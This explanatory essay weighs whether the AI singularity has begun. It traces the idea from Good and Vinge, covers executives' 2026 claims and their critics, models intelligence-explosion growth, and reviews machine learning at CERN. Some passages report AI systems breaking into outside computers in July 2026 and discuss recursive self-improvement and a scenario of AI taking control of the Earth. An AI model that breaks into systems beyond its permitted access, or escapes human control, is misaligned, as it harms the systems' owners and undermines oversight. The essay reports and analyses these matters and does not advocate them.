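# Has the Singularity Already Begun? AI-Assisted Research and the Views of Mathematicians and Physicists

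## Who says the singularity has begun, and what the word has meant

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment over lunch without taking it very seriously, and said he expected it to be "hugely positive" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

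The singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or control. The idea is decades old, and until recently nearly everyone who used the word meant a future event. Between June 2025 and November 2026, several heads of AI companies said it had already begun. Part of their evidence is that AI now does scientific research, from analysing data from large physics experiments to proving famous conjectures. The transition view is that such research already marks the start of the singularity. Its rival, the incremental view, is that AI is one more research tool, continuous with earlier ones.

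A large language model is an AI system trained first to predict text, using a vast body of writing, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes many steps by itself, such as writing and running code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all of them. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either, as NDTV noted in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

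### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. Later writers trace the use of the word for human history to *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958) of his friend, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Within any distance of an essential singularity, however small, a function's values come arbitrarily close to every number. We cannot tell whether the phrase was von Neumann's own or Ulam's paraphrase, and the passage does not discuss thinking machines. Ulam also records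 von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. These could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Popular versions tend to omit this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. Good thought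 it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that the machines of his day were better than people at routine calculation but worse at imagination.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word to Good's idea. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had only had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would merely be a glut of technical riches. He based his expectation of a runaway on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, while people can run a "what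 if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be about as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and that we could not forecast what they would do. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Parts of Vinge's essay are more relevant to the present dispute than its famous dates. Pure AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Another was an interface between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and he suspected that this "intelligence amplification" was the easier route. An AI-assisted proof can therefore fit Vinge's account even if a human mathematician contributed to it, provided the two together can do what no human could. He also argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool,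 "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". His prediction could fail, he wrote, if nobody managed to automate hardware design. Hardware would then stop improving, and the world would get some very powerful computers and a golden age, but progress would end.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, brought the word to the general public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with it around 2045, multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an exponential trend in technology that he believes makes the event inevitable. Taken literally, the mathematical metaphor does not fit, because an exponential curve doubles at regular intervals but is finite at every date, unlike a curve such as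 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite when the time t reaches T. Kurzweil's singularity is better understood as people merging with AI than as growth becoming infinite, and he still speaks of it that way. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are".

By 2005, the word had at least three meanings: a time beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, and a union of people with their computers.

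### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the field's term for the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. The evidence he gave was much more modest than the metaphor. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that scientists were telling OpenAI they were two or three times as productive as before, though these were self-reports, not measurements. He considered it most important that researchers could use AI to do AI research faster. If they could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he argued, the rate of progress would change accordingly.

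Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Altman wrote that OpenAI had only "a larval version" of this, which was not the same as a system that updates its own code without help. Later headlines mostly left out that qualification, but Fortune (2025) noted it at the time and placed him among those who expect a slow or slowish takeoff. The essay describes a singularity that people might live through without much fuss, in which wonders become routine and progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Altman also forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems able to reach novel insights, and the mathematics of 2026 has borne him out.

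Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, posted on X in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* recounts two more specific claims. On 23 March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had in effect already arrived. That claim is about a level of ability and does not imply runaway progress. Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", as The Week reported in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He cited the progress of AI agents, which he called a dress rehearsal for the event. His phrase implies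 that the singularity is still some way off, and he never said that anyone had reached it.

The two declarations that made the news came in July. On the 22nd Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances. Live Science reported in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that he pointed to solved problems in mathematics and to security incidents in which AI systems had broken into outside computers. Altman's podcast remark followed three days later. Shivam read it as a claim about a word more than about any new capability, which seems right, since "The Gentle Singularity" had made the argument a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described how far this use had moved from Kurzweil's. Kurzweil had in mind an unmistakable break, whereas Altman sees a transformation that begins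 while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

In August Musk repeated his claim, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, preferred the phrase "the AI exponential". Alongside these statements, Axios noted in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that no company had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

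The evidence grew much stronger on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and wrote "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista observed in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post. However, he was replying to a comment about the proof, and had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before.

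Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, did offer an argument, which Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Wang ranks proving the Riemann hypothesis above every other intellectual feat in history. He reasons that an AI capable of it has more than enough raw intelligence for nearly every other field, and lacks only context and know-how. Those fields include AI research, so he expects models to automate it soon and to become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". Good made the same argument about a machine he defined as better than people at every intellectual activity, whereas Wang infers such broad ability from the proof of one theorem. The weak point is his assumption that difficulty runs along one scale, so that whoever can do the hardest thing can do everything below it.

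By then the press had taken up the word. In *Welcome to the singularity*, a feature for Fortune, Kahn (2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders say AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. VentureBeat, in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), listed ten days of results in mathematics and physics and judged that the world had crossed a threshold, though not into a "post-human" singularity, because researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results. Altman had said in July that the singularity was here, but he later placed the world on the "eve of the singularity" on another podcast, The a16z Show. Vice picked up the remark in *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?*.

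Most of these speakers run AI companies or hold senior posts in them, and they benefit when investors, recruits and governments believe that something enormous is under way. That is a reason to ask for their evidence, but it does not make them wrong. The incentive also does not lead everyone to the same position. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, dismissed the talk of a singularity.

### The first replies

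Two computer scientists responded to Altman that summer in comments to Business Insider, collected by Shivam. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which seems hard to reconcile with a belief that the runaway has already started. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman, arguing that the security incidents showed AI slipping out of human control.

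The longest of the early replies came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. His first complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* was that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that the technology is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and that nobody has merged with a computer in Kurzweil's sense. He also did not think the future had become any more opaque. To test Good's definition, a machine that surpasses the best human at everything, Marcus returned to ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two of them. He conceded that Hassabis's "foothills" was the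 safer word.

Marcus was right about the definitions, and his complaint still applies. His count holds up less well because he made it months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which bears directly on AI's current standing in scientific discovery.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed in a reply to Musk, written after the proof and quoted by NDTV. He pointed out that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, had argued more generally in the summer that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and that AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks but fails at others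 that any child can do.

This is a good reply to Musk's claim that superintelligence is here, since superintelligence has to be broad. It also addresses the weak point in Wang's argument. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's chain requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so an AI that couldn't drive or cook could still start it if it were good enough at AI research.

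It is also unclear whether anyone would notice the singularity beginning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, compared the moment to falling into a black hole, when the traveller crosses the event horizon and everything still seems the same as before. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued against Altman using Altman's own picture of the curve. He told Live Science that every point on an exponential has a steep climb ahead and a flat stretch behind, so the feeling of standing at a critical point is no evidence of being at one. This objection applies especially to Altman's gradual singularity. If the change arrives bit by bit while life goes on as usual, then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez remarked, each new AI ability can pass for another sign that the singularity has come.

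## What would have to be true for the singularity to have begun

Nobody can check the claim that the singularity has begun without first deciding what would count against it, because otherwise every new AI ability could pass for a sign of it. That is hard because people shift between different meanings of the word. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and an early advocate of Good's idea, divided the discussion into three schools, based on Kurzweil's smooth acceleration, Vinge's unpredictable future and Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that the three support each other in their modest forms but tend to contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, anyone who extends a smooth curve to predict the technology of 2099 cannot also hold that the world after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable. Altman's remark of July 2026 has the same difficulty, because his optimism about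 the singularity is a prediction about a period that, in Vinge's sense of the word, cannot be predicted.

People conflate four tests for the singularity: growth that approaches infinity at a finite date, loss of the ability to predict the future, recursive self-improvement, and a point of no return. Each test requires different evidence, and AI could meet one and fail the others.

### Growth that heads for infinity

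Researchers who model an intelligence explosion often start from one equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Here A is the level AI has reached, dA/dt is how fast that level rises, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent e (a quantity to measure, not the number 2.718) gives the strength of the feedback. If e is below zero, percentage growth falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than an exponential. If e is zero, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If e is above zero, percentage growth rises with A, and A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(ecA₀^e), where A₀ is the starting level.

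Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

| Years | e = −1 | e = 0 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

With e = 1, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With e = 0, every doubling takes just under seven years.

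After two years the two curves differ by about 2%. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows c in advance. An exponential with c = 0.112 matches the explosive curve exactly at the start and at two years, and differs from it by less than 1% in between. No measure of AI's abilities is that precise, so early data are hardly enough to distinguish a coming singularity from steady growth.

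In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and the observer knows the starting pace and the exact strength of the acceleration to look for. For illustration, they set that strength, e, at 0.39 and the initial doubling time at roughly four and a half months. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer needs 130 steps to decide with a 5% risk of error. That takes between six and seven months on average, which leaves about ten months before the level becomes infinite. If each step is a doubling, nine steps are enough, but they take more than 17 months and leave fewer than two months. A real observer with the same record would do worse, because they would know neither the starting pace nor the strength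 of the acceleration.

Extrapolating an explosive growth curve is risky even when the curve fits past data well. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues wrote a month before that date and noted that the population was still finite.

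*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking exercise by Pedersen from early 2026, fitted such curves to five measures of AI progress, including scores on a knowledge test, the price of running models and the time between releases. A straight line fitted four of the five better. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI curved towards a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034, so Pedersen concluded that people's excitement was accelerating while the machines improved steadily. The exercise suggests that the choice of measure can decide the answer, but it is weak evidence that AI is not accelerating, because a test score cannot rise above 100% and one of the series had only two data points.

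Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he takes the fact that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date as a sign that it must stop fitting before then, though it might first fit well over an enormous range of ability. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. For example, if dA/dt equals A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A is still finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and proposes tests for telling the two kinds of growth apart in records of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores.

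What decides between them, in Ord's account, is the time it takes to go once round the loop, from one AI system to the better one that it helps to build. A singularity in the strict sense requires that time to shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues prove a version of this: in their delayed model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in further research removes the infinite date, however strong the feedback. With a delay of three months and their illustrative values, the logarithm of A would still double about every six months. Three months is a realistic figure, since training runs can take that long or longer, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

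No observation could show that a quantity will reach infinity. The closest observable evidence would be a measure with no upper limit that keeps doubling, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The measure would also have to matter. Ord points out that in many recent models, A stands for efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do, so the supply of AI labour explodes while its level of intelligence stays fixed.

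### Prediction, self-improvement and return

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, also described the singularity without requiring an infinity, as a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Predictability is a matter of degree, so one can measure it. The test is whether year-ahead forecasts by people with a good record fail more often than they used to. A startling result is not enough, because science has always produced those. Altman's successful forecast of novel insights in 2026 counts slightly against the idea that forecasting has become harder, but the test requires many forecasts scored over several years.

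People could still predict some things about a machine far cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of Vinge's idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not predict its moves could still have predicted that it would win. Losing the ability to predict an AI's actions would therefore not make human affairs opaque in the way Vinge meant, but losing the ability to predict their outcomes would.

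Recursive self-improvement has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, AI does some of the work of building the next AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that this is already happening. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, says it is slowly arriving but doubts that it is new. He told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint and, in computing, as old as compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine. Chan and colleagues concede the resemblance but think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over, since each advance would then speed up a larger share of the next one.

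The strong form is a self-sustaining loop in which AI progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Nobody has run that experiment, and companies have strong reasons to keep buying chips, so researchers have to estimate the answer from records. They have not agreed on how to measure it. Chan and colleagues propose looking at the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. In September 2026, they judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

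Riemer and Peter reject the claim on a stricter reading. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they point out that a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into another company's computers in July learned nothing from doing so, and making a smarter one takes a new training run that people start. This is a good reply to the idea of a program rewriting itself overnight, but a weaker one to Good's argument, which requires a machine to design a better successor, not to alter itself. A chain of fixed models, each of which did most of the work of building the next, would meet that requirement. The people who start the training runs would matter only if they slowed the chain down or could be relied on to stop it.

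The idea of a point of no return comes partly from Kurzweil. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, in which human life is "irreversibly transformed". The direct evidence for this would be a serious but failed attempt to undo the change. Without such an attempt, one would need good reason to think that any attempt must fail. One would also have to specify the change, because a world that has come to depend on AI and an AI that people cannot switch off are irreversible in different ways. Irreversibility is also far too common to make a singularity by itself, since the invention of printing and the proof of a theorem cannot be undone either.

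### Whether anyone can announce the start

A person can be right that something has begun without being able to see it. Altman wrote in 2025 that the world was past the event horizon, and Bostrom used the same image to explain how somebody could cross without noticing. Bostrom's use of the image fits the physics, since a traveller falling into a large enough black hole feels nothing special at its horizon. However, an astronomer could tell the traveller the moment of crossing, because a well-tested theory lets the astronomer calculate where the horizon lies from a measurement of the black hole's mass.

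The counterpart for AI would be the growth equation with a reliable value of e, which nobody has. The range of uncertainty that Li and colleagues take from earlier work on the returns to AI research runs from below zero to well above it. Altman's image of an event horizon also implies more than that the singularity has begun. A traveller inside the horizon cannot get out whatever he does, so if the world is past it, no later decision by governments, companies or voters could change the outcome. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, allows that Altman's gentler singularity may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle or of a point of no return.

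Seth concluded from his point about exponentials that people will be able to recognize the singularity only in hindsight. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued much the same two decades earlier in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing Kurzweil's chart of accelerating history in 1800 and finding that the singularity was imminent. He added that people inside a great transition cannot see it, just as the first people to talk would not have noticed they were inventing language.

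In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and said that by the singularity he meant an event horizon, not a point of infinity. But he argued that a smooth curve can still have sudden effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its growth from 10 million to 80 million followed a curve of the same shape but had far greater consequences.

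This is a fair answer. If the curve has no special point, its steepness can't show when the singularity began, so anyone who wants to date the start has to look at what the technology does to the world. The answer also undercuts Kurzweil's own remark, in the chapter of his 2005 book that The Kurzweil Library hosts, that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve". Where the knee appears depends on the scale of the chart.

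Seth's argument also holds only for exponentials. On an explosive curve the growth rate keeps rising, so an observer who knew the equation could calculate the time remaining from the current rate. In the example with e = 1, growth of 10% a year means ten years are left, and growth of 20% means five. An observer with good enough measurements would not need hindsight, but early on those measurements would have to be far better than any that exist.

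If people can recognise the start of the singularity only later, then saying now that it has begun is a prediction. "The takeoff has started" means that what is happening will lead to something much larger without any further breakthrough. That may be correct, but supporting it requires evidence that the mechanism is working, and an impressive achievement is such evidence only if it contributes to that mechanism. Vinge foresaw part of this difficulty in his 2005 talk, where he distinguished a hard takeoff, perhaps over in less than 100 hours, from a soft one that would take years and whose beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". People would be having the present debate during a soft takeoff, but they would also be having it if AI were merely improving quickly.

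### Superintelligence by a lower threshold

The economist Noah Smith sets a lower threshold for superintelligence, so his claim does not depend on a forecast. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on Noahpinion, he argues that computers had long been superhuman in speed, memory and calculation, and lacked only language, concepts and pattern recognition. Language models added those at roughly human level. He argues that the combination can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, be expert in every subject at once and work without rest, which no person can do.

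Smith admits that this intelligence is "jagged", meaning that people are still better at some tasks, but he argues that human intelligence is jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do and rabbits have sharper hearing, yet people dominate the planet. This is a serious answer to critics such as LeCun, who judge AI by its worst performances.

Smith has not shown that a superintelligence in the usual sense exists. His own standard is closer to "can do important mental work that no human can". He recalls that in the 1970s a computer checked the enormous number of cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human could have done. By this standard alone, that computer would have been superintelligent, so Smith also requires general ability, which it lacked.

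If Smith is right, the singularity would seem to have arrived by Vinge's 1993 definition, which was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge also expected that arrival to set off a runaway, but Smith's argument doesn't require one. Smith thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgement and intuition, because people may already be close to the limit. He bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had three things it still lacks: lasting autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the entire chain that produces AI. The last of these would also be the most complete form of recursive self-improvement, because it includes hardware. Smith's claim implies that AI could make a large difference to research without improving any further, though he wrote that it was "not clear yet" whether AI was already speeding up science.

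### The transition view as an argument

None of the executives has set out the transition view step by step, but one can assemble an argument from their statements:

1. AI now does work that used to need researchers.
2. Science as a whole has changed pace.
3. AI's own development feeds on this.
4. The change cannot be undone.

According to this argument, if all of these conditions are met, the world has entered the transition that Good and Vinge described, regardless of how daily life feels.

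The claim that AI does researchers' work has the most visible evidence, from data analysis to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Li and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported an AI-generated solution to the problem in September 2026. The test of recursive self-improvement requires that AI can do research, because developing AI is itself a kind of research. This ability also gives some support to the loss of prediction, because people find it hard to foresee what a researcher better than they are will discover. But it is not enough to meet either test, because a machine might prove theorems without making a better machine.

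The claim about the pace of science bears on the test of explosive growth, but a one-time speedup would not meet that test. Suppose AI makes all researchers twice as productive and then has no further effect. In the equation, c doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while e stays at zero, so progress follows a faster exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Altman's scientists who felt two or three times as productive would fit this case. To meet the test, the pace would have to keep increasing, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. A single jump could still matter for prediction if discoveries came faster than people could absorb them.

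AI's feedback into its own development could keep the pace rising, so this premise is relevant to two tests. It is recursive self-improvement itself, and it is the reason to expect e to be above zero. Altman's 2025 essay describes two further loops: the money that AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build robots. Altman presents the first as already under way and the second as not far off. Both depend on factories and construction, so their loop time, in Ord's sense, is long, whereas a software improvement can go back into research almost immediately.

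Only the point-of-no-return test requires that nobody can undo the change. Unlike the other claims, this one implies that a runaway already happening will continue. A loop that people could interrupt next year might have begun by every other test and still come to nothing.

An intelligence explosion does not strictly require science as a whole to have changed pace, because AI development could accelerate rapidly while slow experiments kept biology and chemistry moving much as before. Conversely, AI could speed up every science without ever getting better at improving itself. The incremental view can accept that outcome, and can also grant that AI now does the work of researchers. It disagrees with the transition view about whether AI is improving itself in a feedback loop.

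## Machine learning in the data analysis of large experiments

Particle physicists had used machine learning for decades before anyone saw it as a sign of the singularity, so their field has a long record for testing the claim that AI now does researchers' work. Machine learning means fitting a program's settings to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of the programs that sift collision data are small and built for a single task, unlike language models such as ChatGPT.

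The main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. Protons collide there at nearly the speed of light, and some of their energy turns into new particles. Most of these decay before they reach a sensor, so physicists infer them from the particles they decay into. They use the collider to test the standard model, which covers the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. In 2012 the collider's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, found the Higgs boson, the last particle that the theory predicted.

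### How the detectors discard most of their data

The protons travel in bunches, which cross up to 40 million times a second. About 60 pairs of protons collide in each crossing, according to a talk by the CERN physicist Thea Aarrestad reported by SoylentNews (2026). Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. No computer could store every event, so each detector has a trigger, a filter that keeps a few events and permanently discards the rest.

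CMS filters its data in two stages. The detector's electronics hold the full data for about four microseconds while a coarse summary travels by optical fibre to about 1,000 programmable chips, which roughly reconstruct each event and accept or reject it. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives 3.8 microseconds for this stage, which passes 100,000 events a second, or one in 400. A computing farm then examines the accepted events in more detail. Aarrestad said that less than 0.02% of the data remains after both stages.

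Much of the first-stage selection still uses conventional rules, which pick out energetic particles or particular combinations of them. Learned algorithms have a larger role at LHCb, another of the collider's experiments, because many of the reactions it studies leave no striking trace. By 2018 these algorithms classified 70% of the data that LHCb kept.

### How a classifier separates signal from background

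A classifier is a program trained on examples to sort data into categories. In a collider search, the categories are signal, the process physicists want to study, and background, everything else that resembles it.

ATLAS physicists used classifiers to look for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. Another particle, the Z boson, decays the same way about 1,000 times as often. The physicists took sample events whose origin they knew, mostly from simulations, and described each by 12 features, none of which separated Higgs decays from background (all other events) well by itself. They trained boosted decision trees on these events. Boosted decision trees are a series of small yes-or-no flow charts, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, which together score how much an event resembles a Higgs decay. The physicists then scored the real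 data and found more events at the highest scores than they expected from background alone. The excess came from Higgs bosons.

If the simulation is wrong, a classifier can produce a false discovery, so physicists test the classifier on processes they understand. LHCb, for example, uses a common particle that decays into two muons. Once physicists have firmly identified one muon, they know the other particle must also be a muon and can check whether the classifier labels it as one.

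### The measured gain

Physicists measure the strength of a signal in standard deviations, written σ: how far the data depart from what background alone would give. By convention 3σ is evidence and 5σ is a discovery. With S signal events and B background events, the significance is roughly S/√B. Running four times as long multiplies both S and B by four, which only doubles the significance. If machine learning raises the significance from σ₀ to σ₁, physicists without it would have needed this much more data to do as well:

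extra data = (σ₁/σ₀)² − 1

In *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics* (2018), Radovic, Williams and colleagues compared five Higgs analyses that physicists had done both with and without machine learning. Their figures for extra data, from 15% to 125%, all fit this formula. Each analysis used data from two calendar years, so the last column below gives the extra running time at the same average pace.

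| Experiment and decay | Years | Without | With | Extra data | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, two bottom quarks | 2015–16 | 2.8σ | 3.0σ | 15% | 4 months |
| CMS, two photons | 2011–12 | 2.2σ | 2.7σ | 51% | 12 months |
| ATLAS, two bottom quarks | 2011–12 | 1.9σ | 2.5σ | 73% | 18 months |
| ATLAS, two taus | 2011–12 | 2.5σ | 3.4σ | 85% | 20 months |
| CMS, two bottom quarks | 2011–12 | 1.4σ | 2.1σ | 125% | 30 months |

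Machine learning therefore saved between four months and two and a half years on each measurement. The true savings were probably smaller, because the collider later ran at a higher rate. The sample is also selective, because Radovic and colleagues chose measurements in which machine learning had helped greatly and could use only those published both with and without it. By 2018 physicists had stopped reporting results without it, which makes later gains harder to measure.

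Gains can exceed this range. LHCb used data from 2016 to search for a dark-matter counterpart of the photon, and Radovic and colleagues estimate that reaching the same sensitivity without machine learning would have taken ten years of data.

Machine learning has brought a gain of similar size in neutrino physics. The NOvA experiment sends a beam of neutrinos from Fermilab, near Chicago, to a detector filled with mineral oil that gives off light when a charged particle passes through. Each event yields two images, one from above and one from the side. The NOvA team adapted a network designed for recognising photographs to process both views at once and sort the neutrinos by type. The network selected 40% more of the electron neutrinos the team was looking for, with no loss of purity. *New Technologies for Discovery* (2019) equates the benefit to NOvA's results with that of 30% more exposure,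 through either more beam or a bigger detector.

### From data taking to simulation and storage

Machine learning has since spread to nearly every step between the collision and the published result. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) surveys a year of this work at the four main LHC experiments and distinguishes the methods in use from those still under development.

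Simulation takes a lot of computing time because physicists must follow huge numbers of particles through a virtual detector. ALICE, the experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, already uses a network to generate the electrons and positrons that slow neutrons produce, ten times faster than the full calculation. It is also testing a model that runs about a million times faster for another part of its detector, which it had left out of its standard simulations because the calculation took too long.

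Networks can also compress data. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes a network that condenses each record into a short summary from which physicists can rebuild the original, exactly or approximately. ALICE has tried a network that instead discards signals unlikely to belong to a real particle track. It reduced the number of stored signals by up to 18% without affecting the particles that the physicists used as a check.

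Before analysing events, physicists must work out which particles crossed the detector. Quarks show up only as jets, narrow sprays of particles, and a program called a tagger estimates which kind of quark started each jet. ATLAS found that its taggers improve predictably with more computing power and data, much as language models do. It then trained a tagger seven times the size of its current one on 7.7 billion jets instead of 417 million, and the rate at which charm jets were misidentified as bottom jets fell by a factor of up to 1.8. Giacalone concludes that the taggers are far from their limit. By the trend ATLAS measured, though, ten times as much computing reduces the tagger's error score by only about 15%.

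The next step may be to replace the whole chain of specialised programs with a single model. In October 2026 CERN and the French AI company Mistral announced plans for such a model, trained on billions of simulated collisions, that would reconstruct events, identify particles and flag unexpected signals.

### Thomson's case that the gains are not incremental

Mark Thomson, the British physicist who became CERN's director-general in January 2026, argues that these improvements are more than incremental. The Irish Examiner's *AI to revolutionise fundamental physics and 'could show how universe will end'* reports that he expects machine learning to bring advances in particle physics comparable to the prediction of protein structures, which won Google DeepMind scientists a Nobel prize. His main example is the production of two Higgs bosons at once. Katharine Leney, who works on ATLAS, estimates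 that the field is 20 years ahead of expectations.

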